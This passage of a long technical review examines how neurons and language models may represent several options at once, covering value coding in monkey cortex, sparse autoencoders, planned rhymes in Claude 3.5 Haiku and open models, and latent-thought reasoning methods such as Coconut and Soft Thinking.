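The activity of all the neurons in a region forms a vector, much like a hidden state. For each side of the screen, Johnston and colleagues found the direction in which this vector moves as an offer's value rises. If the directions for left and right were identical, the code would not show which value was on which side, as when a network writes two values along one shared direction. With any angle $\theta$ between them other than 0 or 180 degrees, a decoder can recover both values, and the total variance of its errors is

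$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\sin^2\theta},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in each dimension. Right angles are best. At 60 degrees the variance is a third higher, and at 30 degrees it is four times as high.

In all five regions, the correlation between the two directions (the cosine of $\theta$) was lower than noisy measurements of a single shared direction would give. In four regions it was also clearly above zero, so the angle was between 0 and 90 degrees, an arrangement Johnston and colleagues call semi-orthogonal. In the fifth, the posterior cingulate cortex, the angle was statistically indistinguishable from 90 degrees.

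The two directions use largely the same neurons. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine et al., 2023), an earlier preprint on the same recordings, found no sign that the cells divide into one group for left offers and another for right offers. The code therefore resembles overlapping directions in a shared vector more than separate slots.

### Why the directions are not fully orthogonal

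Most regions don't represent the values at right angles, which is surprising if right angles keep them apart best. Johnston and colleagues suggest that partly aligned directions let the brain apply what it has learned about value on one side of the screen to the other. To calculate the trade-off, they consider only four possible offers, a high or low value on the left or right.

If the effects of value and side simply add, the average responses to these four offers form a rectangle. Let $d_L$ be the length of its value side. This part of the code is the same on both sides of the screen, so it helps generalisation but can't bind a value to a side. Real neurons also respond to particular combinations of value and side, which pushes each corner of the rectangle in its own direction. Let $d_N$ be the distance that these pushes add between corners. The correlation between the two value directions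 is then

$$\rho = \frac{d_L^2}{d_L^2 + d_N^2}.$$

Two kinds of error follow from this geometry. A misbinding error assigns each value to the wrong side. For one high and one low offer, its probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d_N}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A generalisation error occurs when a decoder that has learned to tell high from low on one side misjudges an offer on the other. Leaving out errors in estimating the average responses, its probability is

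$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d_L^2}{2\sigma\sqrt{d_L^2 + d_N^2}}\right).$$

The table shows the results of these formulas for a population in which high and low offers on the same side are always four noise units apart and only the angle changes.

| Correlation | Angle | Misbinding errors | Generalisation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 50% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 8% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 0.7% | 31% |
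| 0 | 90° | 0.2% | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.75, both error rates are below 10%. Partly aligned directions can therefore be a good compromise, but the region where both errors are rare shrinks as the number of features or possible values grows.

Johnston and colleagues estimated the distances and the noise from the recordings and used them to predict how often a decoder would confuse the two offers. The predicted misbinding rate was below chance in every region except the ventral striatum. The experiment could not observe misbinding directly, but the prediction has some indirect support, since the same model predicted generalisation errors that nearly matched those of a real decoder trained on one side and tested on the other.

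Conclusions about single regions are less certain. In the earlier preprint, the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex was the exception, and the ventral striatum did bind value to side. *Nature Neuroscience* published a later version in September 2024. Its abstract, which the Chinese science news site 科学网 (2024) reproduced, still reports distinct directions in all five regions.

The left and right directions come from periods when each offer was on the screen alone or had just disappeared. To look for two values at once, Johnston and colleagues analyzed activity during and after the second offer. The value of the first offer was still decodable in every region except the ventral striatum, and the directions for the remembered and current offers were orthogonal in all five regions. This is good evidence that one population can keep two values apart, but the analysis pools many trials, so the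 values might alternate rather than be present at the same instant.

### Does the separation affect choices?

If the brain uses this separation to choose, poorer separation should lead to worse choices. The earlier preprint compared recording sessions in three regions and found that the monkeys chose the worse offer more often in sessions where the value directions were more alike. The correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.21, and appeared only during the delays after the offers. They probably come from few sessions, because the analysis required at least 30 neurons recorded together and the later paper reports only 12 sessions with at least ten.

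The later paper examines individual trials. It uses a decoder to infer, from neural activity after the second offer, whether the left or the right offer was worth more. In the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, this decoder was less accurate on trials where the monkey chose the worse offer. In the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, there was no clear difference. A decoder for whether the first or the second offer was better showed no such drop in any of the three regions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that on these trials the activity shifts towards a state in which the values of the left and right offers are swapped.

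The drop in performance could also come from how the decoder was trained. The researchers trained it only on trials where the monkey chose the better offer, so the better side was always the side the monkey was about to look at. The decoder may therefore have learned to read the upcoming eye movement as well as the values. On a trial with a bad choice, a signal for the eye movement would point to the worse side even if both values were still correctly bound. That signal would also affect the left–right decoder much more than the first–second decoder, because the order of the offers was random. The drop is therefore consistent with misbinding, but also with the monkey binding both values correctly and choosing badly for some other reason.

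## What can sparse autoencoders say about the number of options held?

In the monkey experiments, the researchers knew that there were two offers and which values to look for. Researchers studying language models rarely know this much in advance, so they use sparse autoencoders to find features that nobody has named yet. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from many hidden states and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. The number of active directions in a state can differ widely from the number of options it holds.

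### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a vector

The encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength:

$$f_i = \max(0,\ u_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is a learned probe and $b_i$ a learned offset, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions $w_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant vector. The reconstruction error is $h - \hat h$. The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* learn by minimising the average of

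$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|w_i\|.$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate, while minimizing the sum of strengths pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative to penalizing the sum, the TopK rule, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

In the four-dimensional example, a sparse autoencoder can miss a weakly active option. Let the probes and directions both be $a$, $b$ and $c$, with an offset of −0.3 each and no constant vector. When options A and B are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.3, so the encoder returns 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The count of two is right, although both strengths are too low. When A's strength is 0.2 and B's is still 1, the readouts are 0.3, 1.02 and 0.3, so the encoder returns 0, 0.72 and 0. The count is now one, and A's contribution remains only in the reconstruction error.

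*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries for the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance.

Transcoders use the same equations as sparse autoencoders, but they predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. The features active at one token therefore describe the outputs of many layers at that token, so counting them doesn't directly measure how many things one vector at one layer contains.

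### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known example of option features. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

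Rhyme features at the end of the first line activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also suppressed both features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

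In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed such features, or the model may not always plan.

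This is good evidence that the model represented two candidates separately and that these features affected its choice. But the poem experiments don't show whether the model evaluated either word. A feature's strength could act as an evaluation, as in the amplitude code, but it could also reflect how common the word is or how well it rhymes. Removing the carrot from the first line would help test this, because it would make "rabbit" less apt without changing the rhyme. If the strengths are evaluations, the "rabbit" feature should weaken relative to the "habit" feature.

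The experiments also don't show how the two words compete. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation backwards from "rabbit", so their graph shows what contributed to that word. They report positive connections from the candidate features to the features for saying "rabbit". If the candidate features with these connections include "habit", the two features partly support the same answer, perhaps because the words sound alike.

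### Do other models plan rhymes this way?

Results from open models vary, partly because researchers test different things. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between hidden states for two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading to it. Their main experiments treat each rhyme family as a unit, so they don't show whether a model held several words from that family.

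A model can also produce a rhyme by looking back at the first line when the rhyme is due. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In every other model they tested, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line, even though the hidden state at the line break contained the rhyme.

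*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar process in Qwen-3 models. Near the end of the second line, the larger models attended to the first line and copied its rhyme features. Changing those features could change the rhyme, but the words the model wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. The largest model had a few features for specific upcoming words, but these seemed to be used to plan short phrases rather than whole lines.

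*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, based on tests of four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word's feature at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme.

One possible explanation is that Jacopin's transcoders lacked the right features. To rule this out for Gemma, Jacopin replaced the whole hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it. The open models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat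 the original experiment on that model.

### Why active features are not a count of options

Even when candidate words have their own features, other active features can represent parts of the same option. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents the rhyme "-ayed" with separate features for its vowel and its final "d", so counting features would count this one rhyme twice.

The number of active features can exceed the number of options because some features represent categories. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found more than 114,000 parent–child pairs in a dictionary of 131,072 entries. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, so if a model considers hash browns for breakfast, all three features may be active for a single option.

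A dictionary can also hide a category by absorbing it into a more specific entry. Suppose "food" has direction $w_F$ and "potatoes" has direction $w_P$, and both are active at strength 1. A dictionary can describe the sum with two entries, or with a single "potatoes" entry whose direction is $w_F + w_P$. The hidden state is the same, but the number of active entries falls from two to one, and "food" appears inactive. In a 2,048-entry dictionary that Peng and colleagues examined, the entry for inputs beginning with "a" detected only 24% of those beginning with "ab", while a separate "ab" entry detected 87%. In a 512-entry dictionary, a single "a" entry had detected 96% of the "ab" inputs.

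The opposite error is to merge several options into one feature. A dictionary with 4,096 features had one that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for these meanings. If an activation vector held two of these meanings as candidates for an ambiguous word, the small dictionary could show only one active feature.

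With a TopK rule, the researcher sets the number of active features in advance. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest, so the same vector could have four times as many active features in one dictionary as in another. They also cite findings that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn different features. Researchers can't tell which dictionary is right from good scores on standard tests. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions barely moved from their random starting values.

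Finally, the reconstruction error may contain options that the count leaves out. If 300 features shared 65% of the variance equally, the remaining 35% could hold about 160 more of the same strength. The TopK autoencoder that Vompa trained on the language model Qwen3-4B explained 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the model's hidden states with the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. A few very large activations probably dominate the variance, so the autoencoder can score almost perfectly while missing weaker features that the model uses.

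### When is there one correct dictionary?

These problems would matter less if every hidden state had one correct decomposition. The earlier uniqueness condition applies when the reader already knows the feature directions. Peng and colleagues ask when the hidden states alone determine those directions.

They assume that each hidden state is a sum of at most $K$ features from a repertoire of $M$, with no negative strengths. They call these features atoms. Mixtures of up to $2K$ atoms must not nearly cancel out:

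$$\|A v\| \geq \gamma \|v\|,$$

where $A$ contains the atoms' directions, $v$ contains at most $2K$ nonzero strengths, and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. The data must also include every combination of $K$ atoms, with enough variety in their strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size can reproduce every hidden state exactly with at most $K$ active entries. A dictionary that always uses fewer than $K$ is impossible, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must use at least $2K$ for some hidden states.

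Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason for this result with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The person could describe the scene with a single word, "sidewalktree". But to describe a lone tree, they would also need a word such as "nosidewalk" to cancel the sidewalk part, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

The argument depends on features sometimes occurring without each other, which may not be true of rival options. If "rabbit" and "habit" were candidates in exactly the same poems, a dictionary could merge them into one feature even if the network scored them separately.

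Trained dictionaries are usually too small to contain every atom, and they reproduce hidden states only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with $m$ entries recovers the most common atoms first. An atom is sure to be recovered if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is how often it is active, $C$ is a constant, and the sum covers all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt m$. Ignoring the constant, that is about 100 atoms for 10,000 entries, although simulations recovered many more. Specific options tend to be rare, so a dictionary may learn "chess" and "capture" long before it learns a particular capture.

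Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Some category features disappeared as dictionaries grew and returned in still larger ones. But this pattern vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features ($k$) as the largest, so the splitting may have come mainly from setting $k$ too low.

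These results support the idea that some features are stable, but the experiments didn't involve a model choosing between options. Even a perfect dictionary of atoms wouldn't show how many options a vector holds, since one option may consist of several atoms.

### What a one-step encoder can miss

A standard encoder takes one inner product per feature and then applies a threshold or a TopK rule. Vompa argues that the encoder therefore has the same limits as linear readout. In the four-dimensional example, a single encoding step missed A at strength 0.2, but matching pursuit recovered it after subtracting B.

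Transformers can in principle also decode step by step, so a language model could recover options that a one-step autoencoder misses. Vompa calls this connection speculative.

In 2026, Vitória Barin-Pacela and colleagues argued that linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail at compositional generalisation, which means recognising familiar features in unfamiliar combinations. Vompa suggests that the limits of linear readout could explain this failure. This matters for counting options because a new chess position or an unusual sentence may combine candidates that never appeared together in the autoencoder's training data. However, an autoencoder's failure to recognise a combination doesn't show that the language model can recover it.

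Iterative encoders are designed to overcome these limits. One, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit. Vompa's alternative, IHT-SAE, first estimates all the strengths in one step. It then reconstructs the hidden state, uses the error to correct all the strengths at once, keeps the $k$ largest, and repeats.

Vompa compared the methods with at most 32 active features. On an image model, the one-step encoder explained 70.0% of the variance, compared with 75.8% for IHT-SAE after 16 rounds and 76.2% for MP-SAE after 32. On Qwen3-4B, MP-SAE damaged the model's predictions less than half as much as the one-step encoder, raising the loss by 0.041 rather than 0.100. IHT-SAE with 16 rounds raised the loss by 0.132.

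Vompa attributes this difference to the wide range of feature strengths in language models. Subtracting the strongest features first makes the weaker ones easier to find, which might also help reveal a weak option beside a much stronger one. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct count of options. Matching pursuit also adds at most one feature per round, so the researcher again sets the maximum in advance by choosing the number of rounds.

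### Five features, two options

Suppose five autoencoder features are active at the line break of a poem like the one about the carrot: "rabbit" at strength 0.9, "small animals" at 0.6, "habit" at 0.5, and two sound features, a short "a" and an "-it" ending, at 0.8 each. To find out how many options these features represent, a researcher sets features to zero and records how the next line ends. The numbers in this table are invented.

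| Features set to zero | Ends in "rabbit" | Ends in "habit" | Ends in another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| "Rabbit" | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| "Small animals" | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| "Habit" | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| Short "a" | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| "-it" ending | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Both "rabbit" and "habit" | 6% | 4% | 90% |

The five features support two options, "rabbit" and "habit". Removing either the "rabbit" feature or the "small animals" feature makes the model less likely to choose "rabbit" and more likely to choose "habit", so both features support "rabbit". Removing the "habit" feature has the opposite effect. Removing either sound feature makes both words less likely but leaves "rabbit" about 2.8 times as likely as "habit", so the two options share those features.

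A word should count as an option held at the line break only if it had its own active feature there and changing that feature selectively changed the choice. The last row shows why appearing after an intervention is not enough. With both candidates removed, the model usually ends the line with another word, such as "inhabit", although no feature for that word was active at the line break. The model could have found it later, while writing the line.

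Other autoencoders could give different feature counts for the same hidden state, even though the model would still have two options. If "rabbit" absorbed "small animals", four features would be active. With a TopK rule and $k = 3$, only "rabbit" and the two sound features would remain, and "habit" would not be counted.

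## Do latent thoughts carry several reasoning paths at once?

An ordinary hidden state contains much besides options, which makes the options hard to count. Some researchers have instead studied models designed to reason with latent thoughts. A latent thought is a continuous vector that the model receives as its next input in place of a token. It could in principle combine several continuations, whereas a model that reasons in words has to commit to one each time it writes a token.

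Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's final hidden state as the next input. Training starts from written reasoning and replaces it in stages. According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, at stage $k$, $k$ latent thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, and the model learns to predict only the remaining steps and the answer. The training data never specify what a latent thought should contain.

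Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, works with existing models and needs no training. The model computes its usual probabilities for the next token, and the next input is the average of the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\tilde e_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k.$$

Here $e_k$ is the input vector of token $k$ and $p_{t,k}$ is its probability at step $t$. If "left" has probability 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". Soft Thinking therefore always puts the alternatives into the input, but it is unclear whether the network keeps them separate. With Coconut, it is also unclear whether the thoughts contain alternatives at all.

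### A graph search in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that latent thoughts can carry out a search. In their task, the prompt lists one-way connections between nodes and names a starting node and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable. A small example has six connections:

$$A \to B,\quad A \to C,\quad B \to D,\quad C \to D,\quad C \to E,\quad F \to G.$$

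The search starts at A, and the possible destinations are E and G.

Zhu and colleagues construct weights for a two-layer transformer that solves every such problem up to a fixed size. Each node $v$ has its own direction $u_v$, at right angles to all the others. After $c$ steps, the latent thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most $c$ steps. At the beginning, the thought is simply the vector for A. Each new thought then takes four operations:

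1. The prompt writes each connection as a source, a target and an end marker. The first layer copies the source and the target into separate blocks of the vector at the end marker.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every connection whose source is among its own nodes. At first, these are A → B and A → C.
3. Attention adds the targets of those connections to the thought, which now contains A, B and C.
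4. The MLP removes anything weaker than a small threshold and gives the remaining nodes equal strength. The network then rescales the vector to length 1.

The first thought is therefore $0.58\,(A + B + C)$. In the next round, five of the six connections start at A, B or C. They add B, C and E once each and D twice, because two of them lead to D. The MLP then evens out the strengths, so the second thought is $0.45\,(A + B + C + D + E)$.

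To answer, the network copies the last thought to an answer token and raises the scores of the two destinations. If it raises both by 1, E scores 1.45, G scores 1 and the other nodes in the thought score 0.45, so the network correctly chooses E.

The number of latent thoughts needed is at most the diameter $D$ of the graph, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from any node to another it can reach. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that reason in written tokens, the best known method uses on the order of $n^2$ tokens for $n$ nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take at most 10 latent thoughts, or roughly 10,000 written tokens. However, Zhu and colleagues don't prove that written reasoning needs this many tokens, and they leave a lower bound to future work.

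In this construction, the nodes are present, separable and used, because the network uses a node's connections only if the thought contains that node. But no node has its own evaluation: they all have the same strength, and the network doesn't check which one is useful until the answer token singles out the destinations. Breadth-first search doesn't need such evaluations, because it explores every branch one step at a time.

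The thought also doesn't record the paths taken to reach the nodes. If we deleted the connection B → D, the second thought would stay the same, because D would still be reachable through C. "Several reasoning paths" therefore only loosely describes a vector that contains the set of nodes reached so far.

### Similar states emerge in training

A hand-built network shows only what is possible. Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on three- and four-step questions from ProsQA, a collection of artificial graph questions. After $i$ latent thoughts, the network had to predict the $i$-th node on a correct path.

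The network that used latent thoughts answered nearly every question correctly. Networks of the same size that wrote out their steps or answered immediately were right about 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A 12-layer network that wrote out its steps reached 83%.

The trained network also resembled the construction internally. Its first layer copied sources and targets to the end markers. At the first step, connections from reachable nodes had an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. The thoughts had larger inner products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones.

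The nodes differed in strength, whereas in the construction they were equal. Nodes at the edge of the search were stronger than those reached earlier, and nodes on the correct path were stronger still. By the fourth step, connections on the correct path had an attention score of 2.23, compared with an average of 0.29 for all reachable connections.

These differences could be the beginnings of an evaluation, with each option's strength representing its value. They could also reflect the training data, which always gave the correct next node. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained another network to predict a random node at the edge of the search instead. It was about as accurate, and its thoughts followed a similar pattern. So the correct intermediate nodes in the training data probably don't fully explain the differences, but the network could still have learned from the final answers which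 nodes to favour.

### Why training on one path preserves the others

It is surprising that a network trained on a single path would keep the alternatives. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified version of the network. If the current thought contains node $u$ with strength $\lambda_u$, the next thought contains node $v$ with strength

$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u,$$

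where $\lambda_v$ is zero if $v$ is not in the current thought. The number $\mu$ measures how strongly the thought attends to connections that start at its own nodes.

During training, the network turns these strengths into probabilities $p_v$ for the next node. Let $d_v$ be the number of connections that lead to $v$ from nodes in the current thought. Starting from zero, $\mu$ then changes at a rate proportional to

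$$d_{\text{correct}} - \sum_v p_v\, d_v,$$

the number for the correct next node minus the average number under the network's own predictions.

In the small graph, the correct path is A, C, E, so the correct next node after the first thought is E, with $d_E = 1$ and $d_D = 2$. At $\mu = 0$ the average is 0.70, so $\mu$ grows. This raises D's probability the most, because two connections lead to it. If the network trains only on relabelled copies of this graph, $\mu$ stops growing at about 1.15, where the average reaches 1. The probabilities are then 23% for D, 21% each for B and C, 12% for E, 11% for A and 6% each for F and G. If $\mu$ kept growing, D would take almost all the probability, leaving almost none for E.

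The alternatives therefore remain because the correct node does not always have the most connections leading to it. $\mu$ grows without limit when it does, and also when training rewards predicting any reachable node.

Strength is also a poor measure of value here. In the resulting thought, D is twice as strong as E only because D has two incoming connections, even though E is the destination.

The proof assumes orthogonal node vectors, a simplified form of attention and a first layer that already copies correctly. But an experiment with an ordinary two-layer transformer matched the proof's main prediction. The difference in attention between connections at the edge of the search and other connections grew during the first stage of training, then levelled off after about 125 epochs. After training with two thoughts, the network also expanded the search correctly for a third and a fourth.

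### Do trained models need their latent thoughts?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether models depend on such thoughts. They call a mixture *forced* if someone builds it into the input, as in Soft Thinking, and *learned* if it emerges in training on a task that rewards parallel exploration. To test the learned kind, they trained Coconut models on ProsQA, some from pretrained language models and others from random weights. They then removed all the latent thoughts.

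| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

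The fine-tuned models lost at most one percentage point. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied each model's output layer to its latent thoughts and compared the probabilities of the nodes. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first thought onwards. The model had apparently worked out the answer while reading the question and then kept it through the later thoughts. When GPT-2 learned to write out its steps, the correct next node dominated at first, and the answer dominated only at the end.

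Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on these questions is often taken as evidence that it searches in parallel. Fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% with Coconut and 85.3% with written reasoning, but it kept the whole advantage without its latent thoughts, which weakens that argument. Latent thoughts may still matter for a few questions, since a fine-tuned model answered 17 of 500 test examples correctly only with them.

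The two-layer network trained from scratch behaved more like Zhu and colleagues described. In its intermediate thoughts, the correct next node had the highest probability, but neighbouring nodes that led nowhere useful also had a substantial share, which is good evidence that alternatives were present.

The fall from 94.5% to 13.8% is weaker evidence that the network used those alternatives. It comes from a single run, and three runs with different random starting points averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. Both figures without thoughts are well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two destinations, so the network must often have named something else. This suggests that removing the thoughts disrupted the format of its answers as well as its search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, which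 rules out this kind of failure, so the drops in the two halves of the table may not be comparable.

The paper's main text reports that extra layers did not lead networks trained from scratch to take shortcuts, but its appendix reports that with 8 or 12 layers, the final answer appeared early, without a progression through intermediate nodes. Across three runs, the 8-layer networks averaged 83.4% with latent thoughts and 67.9% without, so they depended on these thoughts much less than the two-layer network did.

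Pretraining may explain why the fine-tuned models behaved differently, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The networks trained from scratch worked on a simplified version of ProsQA with only 40 tokens. They also learned to predict one node at a time and never saw a whole written solution in Coconut training. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first taught such a network to reason in writing and then trained it with latent thoughts, it still kept the alternatives, so learning to predict written steps doesn't always remove them.

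Other findings also suggest caution about the claim that Coconut's latent thoughts encode several reasoning paths, which the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) treats as demonstrated. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy was 32.65% with either 6 or 21 latent thoughts. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that Coconut's thoughts become more alike as their number grows. If each thought extends an incomplete search, adding thoughts should help, though the questions in these tests may not have needed a longer search.

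### Width matters more than depth

If a thought has to hold many nodes at once, a wider vector should help. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared networks with about 15 million parameters each, in which the networks with more layers were narrower. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Layers | Width | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
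| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide, shallow networks were more accurate and depended more on their latent thoughts. Adding layers did little for very narrow networks. Among those with at most 64 dimensions, the best result was 68.3%, from a network with 12 layers.

This fits the idea that the number of nodes limits the search, but the networks needed more dimensions than that number alone would suggest. The graphs were about 28 nodes wide, and two-layer networks reached only 67.1% with 128 dimensions and needed 384 to pass 90%. Part of the reason may be that the vectors must hold more than a thought. Zhu and colleagues' construction uses three blocks with one dimension for each token, so a vocabulary of 40 tokens takes 120 dimensions, not counting any for position.

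Narrow vectors also make attention less precise. If the networks kept eight attention heads throughout, each head had only eight dimensions for telling nodes apart at a width of 64. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a limit on how much one latent thought can hold from a limit on how well the network can read it.

### What the graph questions leave out

Even the successful networks provide little evidence about interference. With 768 dimensions and 40 tokens, every token could have its own orthogonal direction. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and many other features, so the directions for its options would overlap. Each node in these graphs is also a single token, whereas a step in a real argument may need many features that have to stay together.

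Removing one node from a thought would show more about how the network uses its thoughts than removing all of them. In the small graph, if we remove C from the first thought, the next one should contain A, B, C and D, because the connection from A brings C back. E would be missing, so if the network answers then, it should favor neither E nor G. Removing B instead should change nothing, because C still leads to D and E. If a trained network showed this pattern, it would be using the nodes individually.

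Testing whether a latent thought holds a separate evaluation of each option would require a different question. For example, every connection could have a length, and the network could have to choose the nearer of two reachable destinations. It would then need to carry a distance for each node and update it whenever it found a shorter route. The latent thoughts in Zhu and colleagues' task need to contain only the set of reachable nodes, which would not be enough here.

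### Soft tokens inside pretrained models

Soft Thinking is easier to test on large models because the mixture is in the input from the start. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran it on QwQ-32B, a language model trained for reasoning, with 500 mathematics problems. Every 50 tokens, they used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the hidden states of several earlier layers to get a probability distribution over tokens at each one. The distribution's entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is.

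The entropy at each layer was almost the same whether the model reasoned with soft tokens or ordinary ones. Because the two runs could have differed in content, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also replaced one soft token at a time with its most likely component and left the rest of the run unchanged. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

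The high similarity inside the network isn't good evidence that it discards the alternatives, because the mixtures on average contained little besides the top token. Their weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, slightly less than a 95–5 split between two tokens. If those two tokens had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the mixture would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the stronger one before entering the network. The similarity inside the network is therefore about what one would expect even if the network preserved the mixture perfectly. Where several tokens did have substantial probability, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, and uncertainty about which bracket to use doesn't amount to considering two solutions.

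A better test gives equal weight to the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens. These inputs were far from any single token, but by the middle layers the hidden states were again close to those from the most likely token alone. With three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of the problems, compared with 97.1% for ordinary reasoning, but it used about a quarter more tokens. The surrounding text probably determines which of the three the network continues from.

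*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing text. Taking the strongest token from every soft mixture produces a chain that closely resembles what the model writes when it always picks its most likely token. Soft Thinking therefore seems to follow the single most obvious path most of the time.

### Where the mixture disappears

To test whether pretraining causes this collapse, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the language model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed, but stayed near its maximum in a copy with random weights. In saved versions of Pythia, the final entropy fell gradually over the course of training.

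Their explanation is that training on next-token prediction rewards a model for committing to one token. Coconut feeds back the final hidden state, and Soft Thinking builds its next mixture from the final probabilities. If these almost entirely favor one token, the next latent thought carries few alternatives in either method. The same drop in the last layers occurred in GPT-2 after Coconut training.

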